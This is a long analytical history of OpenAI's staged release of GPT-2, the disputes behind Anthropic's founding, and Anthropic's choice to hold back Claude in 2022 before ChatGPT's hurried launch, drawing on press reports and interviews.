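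Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did replicate GPT-2 that August, and they published their weights. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* puts the value of the cloud computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted code from Grover, a similar model built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and reported results close to OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that they had shown it wasn't.

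OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Yet OpenAI knew of no public model of the full size at the time, partly because other developers, including Grover's developers and the software company Hugging Face, had also chosen to hold back their largest models at first. By November other organisations had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was finishing its own release schedule mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

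### Criticism and defence

Newspapers reported that AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release", according to The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. OpenAI's announcement does not contain that phrase, but the coverage added to the suspicion that OpenAI had withheld the model for publicity. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

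Other critics worried about the effect on research. The newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI* pointed out that nobody could check OpenAI's results without the code and training details. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's experiments partly support him, since detectors trained on text from small versions did worse on text from larger ones. But in May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each size, which let outsiders train a detector on the full model's output without having the model.

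OpenAI had to choose a staged release before anyone could know how much misuse would occur, so the fact that little turned up is a weak criticism of the decision. Clark argued at the time that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need many past examples of how to handle risky work, and that OpenAI had to create some because none existed. His argument did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, accepted this point about precedent, though she thought the staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* also defended the practice of weighing possible misuse before each release.

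Practising early can backfire if the warnings turn out to be exaggerated, because people may discount the next one. Clark later became more cautious about such forecasts. In a 2024 retrospective that Willison (2024) quotes, he warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify present-day policy, though he stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI systematically.

Staged release continued after GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large AI models, recommended that outside auditors examine models during a staged release. It also proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers would not have to fear losing it over an unflattering result, a protection OpenAI's partners lacked in 2019.

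### How long OpenAI kept the capability to itself

OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, but this delayed public access to a model of that size by only about six, because a comparable one was available by then. No one knows what the delay prevented, but OpenAI used the time for the credibility studies, the detectors and the sharing agreement.

For anyone who wants AI to develop slowly, the result looks worse than if OpenAI had never built GPT-2. Leahy and the Brown students both followed OpenAI's published method, and Nvidia trained a model of the same design that was more than five times as large. Other labs were already training larger language models before February, but OpenAI's announcement probably sped up this work, and withholding the weights made no difference to that.

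The two students needed six months with a detailed paper, borrowed code and free hardware, so that figure is also not a general measure of how long a lab can keep a capability to itself. A lab that said nothing might have kept its lead for longer, while one with poor security might lose it in days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later.

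Costs have also changed since 2019. By 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy could reproduce GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Willison (2024) describes how Karpathy's code could train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20. But training a leading model had become far too expensive for students, with GPT-4 costing more than $100 million, so the rivals who matter are now companies with their own money at stake. OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2019, so it gave up no revenue by waiting. That changed once it began charging for access to GPT-3.

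## The departure from OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic

In December 2020, Dario Amodei told an OpenAI staff meeting that he and six colleagues were leaving to start an AI company focused on safety, which became Anthropic. His team had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and OpenAI had first given outside customers access to GPT-3 that year. By then, Amodei had been quarrelling with OpenAI's other leaders for about three years, partly over how to handle a dangerous technology and partly over rank, credit and who worked on what.

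Most of the detail comes from two articles published in 2026. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal wrote one after interviewing current and former employees of both companies, and the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried it. Kevin Roose wrote the other for The Atlantic, and the Chinese journalist 龙 summarised it at length in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). Most of the witnesses are anonymous. By 2026 both companies were preparing to go public, so each had a reason to make the other look bad.

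### The layoffs and the plan for governments

Brockman tried and failed to recruit Amodei for OpenAI's founding team in 2015. In early 2016 Amodei was working on AI at Google and living in a San Francisco group house with his sister Daniela, who worked at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good and took the dangers of AI seriously before most people did.

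Hagey and Jin describe a debate in that house. Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most bullish forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Amodei still joined OpenAI a few months after the debate. Brockman later came to see the exchange as capturing a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

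By 2017, an OpenAI project to train AI agents to play games and use computers was floundering. Musk, then the main donor, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 staff, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel. They were unrelated to AI safety, but they lowered his opinion of Brockman and Sutskever, who had drawn up the list.

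That autumn Amodei hired an adviser on ethics and policy, who suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the lab could coordinate the AI companies and later connect them with the US government, as a step towards international control of advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei regarded selling AGI to Russia and China as close to treason and considered resigning.

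Roose, as 龙 summarises him, calls the idea the "Countries Plan" and attributes it to Brockman and Sutskever. Governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. They reasoned that states would eventually take such a technology away from a private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it while it needed the money. Five people described the plan to Roose. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, another summary of his article, the plan began as an international consortium to share AGI's benefits and manage its risks, and only later became an auction.

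In December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to object. He wrote that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights abuses and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He was already worried about starting a race three years before he left, though between states rather than companies. The worry was reasonable, because an auction for AGI fetches a high price only if each government fears another will win it. OpenAI would have profited from the kind of race its charter warned against a few months later.

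An OpenAI spokesperson disputed part of this, telling The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. This statement and Amodei's email could both be accurate if OpenAI does not count selling early access, or rights to a future system, as selling AGI. The email is good evidence that colleagues had proposed such a plan to him, but not that OpenAI would have carried it out. It is also unclear how long the idea lasted. Hagey and Jin report that it circulated only briefly, while according to Roose, Microsoft's investment in 2019 ended it.

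### Promises, credit and the language project

After Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman did. Then, in a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman accidentally revealed that Altman had also promised that he and Sutskever could dismiss Altman if his performance ever disappointed them. The promises don't strictly contradict each other, since the power to remove a chief executive is different from running the company. But Amodei had wanted to keep Brockman and Sutskever from holding power, and he felt that Altman had given it to them.

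The next fight was over Brockman's involvement in language models. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the new work. Dario Amodei, then research director, refused to let him. Daniela Amodei, whom Brockman had recruited to OpenAI, led the project with Radford and offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his reasons, including that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. Radford felt that the executives were using him in their own fight. Altman and Brockman conceded.

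Hagey and Jin mention no safety reason for keeping Brockman out. His exclusion matters because it left the Amodeis in control of the research that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Dario also thought OpenAI gave him too little credit. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and he was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were about to show the slides to Barack Obama without him. The next year he asked to be promoted to vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November 2019 he told the board by email that Dario would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on."

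### The Microsoft deal and GPT-3

In 2019 OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei wanted to protect the charter's promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI and start assisting it. The most likely way to do that was to let the rival acquire OpenAI, so an investor who could veto an acquisition could block the promise. According to 龙's summary of Roose, Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no such veto, and Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei came to believe that Altman had either given up the point to close the deal or never raised it, and had then lied to him.

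This serious accusation rests on Amodei's inference about talks that Altman was conducting. The request is better evidence of Amodei's priorities, because he was using his influence to seek a clause that could only have taken away OpenAI's independence.

Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that Amodei's safety team also delayed Microsoft's funding by several months because it worried, before OpenAI had begun training GPT-3, that the model might reach the level of AGI. GPT-3 came nowhere near AGI. The team's alarm seems to have been sincere, but colleagues who had seen it prove unfounded had less reason to defer to the next one. Former colleagues told Roose that Amodei would declare a course of action morally right because of safety as a shortcut to winning any argument, and that this annoyed people outside the safety teams.

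Amodei was also secretive. According to Z Finance, he pushed for reviews of "information hazards" (findings that are dangerous to spread) while OpenAI was still encouraging its staff to share their work, and he made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. This gave Altman some reason to distrust Amodei, whose own complaints about Altman were largely about things Altman had kept from him.

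GPT-3 led to two more disputes. During its private test, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers and received one. Amodei later claimed to have found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. In 2020 Altman also met the rapper Kanye West, who was behaving erratically at the time, and offered him early access. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, stopped West from getting it. Choosing early users carefully was OpenAI's main safeguard for a model it offered as a service, so the disputes were about safety as well as personal conduct, though nobody claims that an early customer did any harm.

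### "The Divorce"

Early in 2020 Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him about it, and Daniela called that executive into the room. According to Hagey and Jin, the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said she told him. By March relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. In his review, Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. Altman had read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point.

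Amodei had been thinking of leaving since at least 2019, when he considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who led OpenAI's research on how models improve with size, suggested taking everyone who cared about safety and starting a company instead. Seven people eventually agreed, and they set up a secret Slack channel called BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business-school term for what a negotiator will do if the talks fail.

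Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Roose reports that he also demanded that the safety team be able to veto new products. Amodei expected Altman to refuse most of these demands but hoped to force a compromise. The veto was less radical than it sounds, since Altman himself had planned in 2015 to require the board's consent for dangerous releases.

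The two sides called the settlement "the divorce". In 龙's summary, the departing group had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI employees, after which neither side would poach from the other for a year. The departing group could also take some internal research documents, and both sides promised never to disparage each other in public. When Amodei announced the departure in December, OpenAI removed the seven from the video call, cancelled their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. Within weeks, nearly a dozen others had followed the Amodeis out of OpenAI.

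### Three explanations of the break

At first, the founders talked publicly about research. When Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021, it described its goal as building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploying them for people's benefit (Matuschak, *Anthropic AI*). Around the same time, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the split followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. In March 2022, Daniela Amodei said the founders had wanted to bring their group together to do a focused kind of research.

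By September 2023 the emphasis had moved to trust, with Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reporting that Dario Amodei had left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. In early 2026, after OpenAI took on classified work for the US Defense Department during Anthropic's dispute with the department, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff and said he had often seen this pattern of behaviour from Altman.

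The agreement not to disparage each other explains much of the early restraint, so that restraint doesn't show that the founders thought better of Altman in 2021 than they did later. The harsher statements need discounting too, because by 2026 the companies were direct competitors, and Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic had an internal strategy of presenting itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Amodei's 2017 email deserves more weight than either, because he wrote it before he had a company to promote.

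Hagey and Jin attribute the break to power and credit as well as safety. Karen Hao, in her book *Empire of AI*, treats the personal and principled complaints as nearly the same thing. In the chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), she writes that Amodei saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, and his lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, as immoral behaviour that could put humanity's future at risk. Anyone who expects AGI to give its owner enormous power has to care about the owner's honesty. That helps explain the quarrel over Microsoft, and perhaps the one over customer lists, but does little to explain the anger about Obama.

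OpenAI has said less on the record, where it has only denied the claim about selling AGI. Privately, its employees described the Amodeis to Roose as power-hungry people who advertised their virtue and sped up the AI race while warning about AI. Brockman's review of Daniela, and the promise Altman extracted from Dario about other people's projects, suggest that OpenAI's leaders saw the two as difficult executives who used safety to get their way.

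The claims against each side have very different support.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Amodei warned that raising money from governments would feed an arms race | His email of December 2017 |
| OpenAI executives wanted governments to bid for rights to AGI | Five people who spoke to Roose, against OpenAI's denial |
| Altman promised Amodei equal publicity, on conditions | Altman's email of November 2019 |
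| Altman made conflicting promises in 2018 | Unnamed people who spoke to Hagey and Jin |
| Altman misled Amodei about Microsoft's terms | Amodei's own belief |
| Altman concealed some GPT-3 customers | Amodei's own claim |

The two emails support the view that Amodei cared about both safety and his own standing. It is harder to tell which mattered more to him in December 2020. His conditions are the best guide, but they were mixed, since a safety veto would have protected the public, while refusing to work with Brockman served a personal grudge. If the leaders had trusted one another, they might have resolved their disagreement about safety by compromising over products. But if Amodei had wanted only a higher position, he could have left for DeepMind.

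### The case for another lab

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, believes it improves the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and deals with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

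The memo does not explain why a public-good company should train large models when it could study other people's. One reason is that some safety research needs a powerful model to work on. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Amodei's team at OpenAI pioneered. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Testing this method on a weak model does not show whether it would restrain a capable one. In 2020 OpenAI had the most capable language model, and according to 龙, the founders left with no GPUs, no data and no working laptops. Without a model of their own, they would have needed their former employer's permission to continue this research.

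This argument justifies having a strong model, but not the strongest one. A lab one generation behind would meet most of the same faults a little later and would put no pressure on anyone. To justify working at the frontier, the founders needed a second argument, that someone is going to build AGI and it had better be someone careful.

Roose traces this belief to Leo Szilard, the physicist who worked out the nuclear chain reaction and is Amodei's scientific hero. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, he explains that Szilard first tried to keep the discovery secret and, when that failed, urged the US government to build the bomb before the Nazis could. Roose considers Amodei's view sincere, not a marketing stunt. The precedent is less comforting than it looks, because Germany never came close to building a bomb and because Amodei, unlike Szilard, who tried secrecy first, co-wrote the paper that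 explained how GPT-2 worked.

Hao describes Amodei's position as speeding up AI development while slowing down its adoption. On this argument, a careful lab has to build quickly to stay ahead of careless ones, but it can release slowly because staying ahead does not require customers. The drawback is that unreleased capabilities build up, creating an overhang.

The remaining argument is that a successful lab can influence other labs. If it adopts a precaution, its rivals' employees and customers can ask why they don't have it, and legislators can see that the precaution is commercially viable. Rivals and legislators could ignore the same recommendation from a lab with no commercial weight. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long criticism published in November 2026, CA23 (2026) credited Anthropic with probably making some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise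 have been, and added that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. CA23 still thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic seems unlikely to end up with even a month's lead to use for safety.

These arguments conflict in practice. A lab can influence its rivals only if it is big enough to matter to them, but the bigger it gets, the more it looks like another competitor. In a 2021 founding document, Amodei imagined a safety lab of about 50 people and guessed that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. It is hard to see how a lab that small could raise that much money without a great deal to sell.

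### Legal form and first money

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. That was enough to train models on the scale of GPT-3, but it was just over 1% of what Amodei estimated AGI would cost, so the founders would have to raise more.

The founders set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Directors may give up profit for safety but are not required to, and in most cases only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose. OpenAI had adopted a different structure in 2019, with a non-profit in control and a cap on investors' returns.

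In 2023 Anthropic announced a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. This addresses the weakness that Amodei had run into at OpenAI, where he wanted to answer to the board because he did not trust the chief executive. Amodei is now chief executive of Anthropic, and the trustees are partly meant to restrain him and his investors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' agreement.

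The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, counts its unusual governance in its favour. He judges its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Both Amodeis also limited their own gains by pledging to give away 80% of their founding shares. After Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, each sibling's stake was worth more than $21 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026). The pledge covers about $17 billion of that, leaving each of them around $4 billion. Their personal financial interest in Anthropic's growth is smaller than that of most founders but still large, and the pledge doesn't reduce outside investors' interest.

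### Did the founders speed up AI?

Anthropic's critics argue that the people who left OpenAI because it was moving too fast had done a great deal to speed it up. They also argue that, by founding Anthropic, these people gave OpenAI another company to race against.

The first charge is largely correct. In 2017 Amodei argued in a 26-page internal paper, *Big Blob of Compute*, that machine intelligence is mainly a matter of scale. According to 龙, the paper turned OpenAI towards large language models. Amodei's team then worked out "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a model will improve as it grows. Paying for a much bigger model had been a gamble, but a lab could now estimate the improvement in advance and show it to an investor. OpenAI went on to build GPT-3, which CMSWire calls the seeds of ChatGPT. The Amodeis had fought to control this research, so they can hardly blame Brockman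 or Altman for its results.

*Gods and Demons* lists scaling laws, code generation and RLHF among the projects that began as safety research and later made OpenAI's fortune. Hao adds that many safety-minded staff felt the company had taken their work and twisted it. The complaint is somewhat convincing for scaling laws, which can help forecast when dangerous abilities will arrive. It is less convincing for RLHF, because a method that gets a model to do what people want also makes the model easier to sell, and RLHF's inventors could have foreseen that.

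The usual defence is that other people would have scaled up language models anyway, as Nvidia soon did, so the founders probably only made large language models arrive sooner. Nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner, but it could be anything from a few months to a few years. Losing that time is still bad on the founders' own view. Amodei has put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 25%, according to Z Finance, and someone who believes that should want every extra month to prepare.

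On the second charge, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model gives a rough idea of the effect of adding a competitor. An extra team makes a narrow lead more likely, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. The average gap between first and second place falls from a third of the range of capabilities with two teams to a quarter with three. If every team knows the others' capabilities, with *μ* = 2 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the third team raises the chance of disaster from 41.7% to 53.1%.

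Hostility matters more than the number of teams in these calculations. With three teams and an enmity of only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 31.6%, which is lower than for two teams that each consider the other's success as bad as a catastrophe. The founders would fairly object that every team in the model is equally willing to cut corners, whereas they created Anthropic to be less willing. But the result about hostility is still awkward for them, because they founded the company out of distrust for the people running the leading lab, and Roose reports that each side still despises the other. This hostility will make it hard for the two labs to slow down together.

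The departure also left OpenAI without much of the team behind GPT-3. When Amodei announced it, staff filled the meeting's chat with questions about who would now train GPT-4. The loss may have slowed OpenAI for a while, which would have offset some of the pressure from a new competitor. OpenAI also lost the people most likely to object to a risky release. Hao writes that the growing AI safety movement supplied new recruits to both companies, so these effects may not have lasted long.

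Whether founding Anthropic made matters worse depends on what else the seven would have done. Staying at OpenAI without a veto would have meant building GPT-4 for leaders they distrusted. A small institute with no large models would have added no competitor, but it would have depended on other companies for anything worth studying. DeepMind was the strongest alternative. Amodei had considered it in 2019, it had the computing power he needed, and joining it would have strengthened a leading lab without creating a new one. But joining would also have increased the concentration of power that OpenAI's founders had feared in 2015, and Google would have made the final decision on every release.

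Daniela Amodei later told Roose that she and her colleagues wondered whether they might accidentally be making things worse. In 2021 they could still answer that Anthropic had released nothing, so its rivals had nothing to copy from it. They could no longer rely on that answer once they had a working model, which they did by the summer of 2022.

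## Claude in 2022: held back before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. For about half a year before that release, Anthropic had a working model but did not offer it to the public. Dario Amodei has since said that he and his colleagues were afraid of starting a race. But rumours of the project reached OpenAI, and people familiar with the matter have told reporters that OpenAI timed ChatGPT's release in response.

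### What existed, and who could use it

The spring date comes from *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic posted on 8 March 2023, six days before it launched Claude. TIME reported that the model was finished in the summer of 2022. Both dates could be right, because they may refer to different stages of training. A lab first trains a model to continue text and then trains it further to behave like an assistant.

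Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann has described an early version of Claude that friends used in Slack. A Slack bot needs no website, accounts or billing of its own, so Claude could have answered questions well in mid-2022 and still been far from a product. If those friends worked elsewhere, people outside Anthropic also knew about Claude.

Anthropic then tested Claude more widely, including in a closed beta (a trial for invited users only) that TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT* dates to late 2022. In its launch announcement of 14 March 2023, *Introducing Claude*, Anthropic wrote that it had spent "the past few months" testing with partners including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo.

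Even the launch was closer to limited access than to a full release. Businesses had to apply to use Claude, either in a chat window or through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Some time later, Anthropic let selected guests at a San Francisco event try the chat version. The chat version had a waiting list of tens of thousands, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic quietly expands access to Claude private alpha at open source event*.

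It is hard to say how good the 2022 version was. After Anthropic had been improving the model for months, the AI company Scale compared it with ChatGPT and called it a serious competitor. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* reports that Scale found Claude more likely to refuse improper requests and more natural in its writing, but worse at coding and about equally poor at logic and mathematics.

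Anthropic said in March 2023 that it was deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and what the public could use had narrowed, which implied that Claude had been well ahead in 2022. No outsider has confirmed how large the gap was. It closed quickly in any case, because OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day Anthropic launched Claude.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's first explanation for holding Claude back was a few sentences in a long statement about its research. It wrote that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published nothing. As an example, it said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research rather than deploy it publicly.

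Later explanations put more weight on competitors. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic arguably could have seized "the ChatGPT moment" but was not sure it wanted to be the company that set off a race. By February 2026 he sounded more certain. He said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, as NDTV reported, that Anthropic did not release Claude because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

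Anthropic's emphasis later changed, but it already feared a race. In its 2023 statement, it warned that rapid progress could trigger competitive races in which companies deploy untrustworthy systems. A lab also has little reason to be careful about demonstrating a capability unless it expects others to react. The two reasons are mostly parts of the same argument, that holding back delays the race and gives the lab time for safety research.

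Wanting time for safety research and wanting to avoid a race are different reasons to hold back a model, and Anthropic's explanations fit the second better. If it had only wanted to do safety research, it could have sold Claude and studied it at the same time, unless it was short of staff or chips. It would also have stopped waiting when the research was finished. Instead, Anthropic said it went ahead in 2023 because the gap was narrowing, and Amodei said in 2026 that the company felt free to release Claude once another company had started the race.

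All of these statements date from after ChatGPT's success, when people wondered why a company with a similar model had not launched first. OpenAI's founders left emails that show what they were thinking in 2015. An Anthropic email from the summer of 2022 that weighed a launch against the risk of a race would be stronger evidence of the company's reasons than anything Amodei has said since.

Amodei also conceded to Kamath that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models", which weakens his case. If the strongest rivals already knew what such a chatbot could do, releasing Claude would have taught them little about the technology, though it would have shown them how much the public wanted it. Public demand did turn out to be the important discovery, but hardly anyone expected it in mid-2022.

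### Money, computing power and readiness

Anthropic could afford to have no customers in 2022. The Decoder reports that it had raised about $700 million without starting from a concrete business model. Lack of money is therefore not a good explanation for the delay, though a young company can have other ordinary reasons for not launching a product.

Money may help explain why Anthropic launched Claude, though Amodei's account of the decision mentions only the race. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that was Anthropic's biggest funder, went bankrupt in November 2022. A company that has lost its biggest funder has a stronger reason to show investors a product. Google later invested $300 million.

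A lack of computing power is a more serious explanation. At the March launch, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic had spent several months investing in the infrastructure to serve Claude and was confident it could meet demand. This suggests that the company could not have served a large number of users in the summer of 2022. Even OpenAI, which had been selling access to its models since 2020, ran out of GPUs and database connections after launching ChatGPT.

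A chip shortage would have prevented a large launch, but Anthropic could still have sold Claude to a few companies and put the rest on a waiting list, as it did in March 2023. Anthropic may also have lacked the infrastructure because it had decided to wait, and so had little reason to build it. Lack of readiness probably explains some of the delay between spring and autumn 2022, and much less of the delay after that.

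The preparations raise a further doubt about Amodei's account, in which Anthropic felt free to launch only after somebody else had. "Several months" before mid-March would be autumn or early winter, and the closed beta also dates from late 2022. If either began before 30 November, Anthropic was already preparing to offer Claude commercially while it was supposedly waiting for a rival to go first. The published dates are too vague to show whether that happened or whether both began in December, which would fit his account.

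### The rumour and the two-week launch

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. OpenAI's staff liked its conversational style and began building a similar interface for GPT-3.5, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with ChatGPT's head of product, describes a volunteer team that worked for a couple of months on narrower ideas, such as meeting bots and coding tools. People who tried the prototypes kept using them for everything else, so the team decided to release something open-ended.

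Reuters published the most detailed account of the timing in June 2026, in an article that Daily Sabah carried. Some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", while co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. At one point, officials considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready without delay. One person recalled that the team suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks".

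Four anonymous people familiar with the matter gave Reuters this account. Karen Hao tells much the same story in *Empire of AI*, with a rumour about Anthropic followed by an order to launch within weeks. Her book came out well before the two companies' plans to sell shares gave people a new reason to talk up their rivalry. Some former employees may have spoken to both Reuters and Hao, so the two accounts are not necessarily independent.

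People at OpenAI have given other reasons for launching ChatGPT when it did. In 2024 Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two researchers who worked on ChatGPT, told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote. Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or at least for something more polished, especially after Facebook had to withdraw its Galactica bot because it invented research. Schulman and Altman both thought it important to give people access to AI early. The Verge also noted an earlier New York Times report that some team members feared competitors would launch first.

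Turley and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, looked back on the launch on the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025). Turley said the team was "adamant to get feedback and data" and that the coming holidays forced it to get something out. This matches the launch post, in which OpenAI wrote that it would apply lessons from the release when deploying more capable systems.

These accounts match on timing, since Fedus and Kim also remember a two-week sprint that made the team cancel its Thanksgiving plans. The accounts are also compatible on most of the causes. Schulman's project explains why OpenAI had a chatbot to launch, and the belief in early release explains why its leaders were willing to launch it, but neither explains why the order came in mid-November. Feedback would have been just as useful in October, and the holiday dates were known in advance. Of the proposed causes, only the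 rumour and Galactica's failure were new that fortnight, and Galactica's failure was a reason to wait.

The rumour therefore probably determined when OpenAI released ChatGPT, though not its decision to build it. If so, Anthropic's caution failed at its weakest point, because it depended on every friend or business partner who tried the model to keep quiet. OpenAI heard only that a rival had a chatbot and assumed the rival would release it. It had no way of knowing that Anthropic meant to let somebody else go first, because Anthropic explained this publicly only in March 2023. Fudenberg and Koh's models of racing firms predict this kind of failure, because a firm cannot match a rival's restraint unless it can observe it.

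### What the hurry cost

The rush left less time to check ChatGPT. Most of the system existed by mid-November, but Kim told The Verge that nobody had yet tested its security weaknesses. The team spent much of the sprint on red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions, and Chen recalls that he found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The night before the launch, OpenAI was still debating whether to go ahead.

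The launch of ChatGPT was so low-key that many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, testified at the 2026 Musk trial that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Altman's 2015 plan had given the board a veto over releases that might endanger humanity.

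OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT was nowhere near that dangerous. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 for months, so the launch added a free and easy interface to a capability that was already public. ChatGPT gave students a new way to cheat and gave many people false statements in a confident tone, but a few more weeks of testing would not have prevented either. The episode is better evidence of how OpenAI made release decisions than of harm from the release. One rumour led the company to compress its testing into a fortnight, and it did not need its safety staff or board to approve the launch.

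OpenAI's leaders also didn't expect ChatGPT to attract so much attention. Greg Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). About 50 friends and relatives of the team had tested the prototype, and Fedus remembers that roughly one in ten used it every day. When staff guessed how many people would use the public version, most said between 10,000 and 50,000. It passed a million users in five days, and Google treated it as an emergency.

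### Months gained and months lost

It remains unclear how much earlier the race would have started if Anthropic had released Claude immediately, or how much later if Anthropic had never built it. The table treats the release of ChatGPT as the start of the race.

| What might have happened instead | Date of the first popular chatbot | Effect of what Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude in the summer | 30 June 2022 | Race delayed by 5 months |
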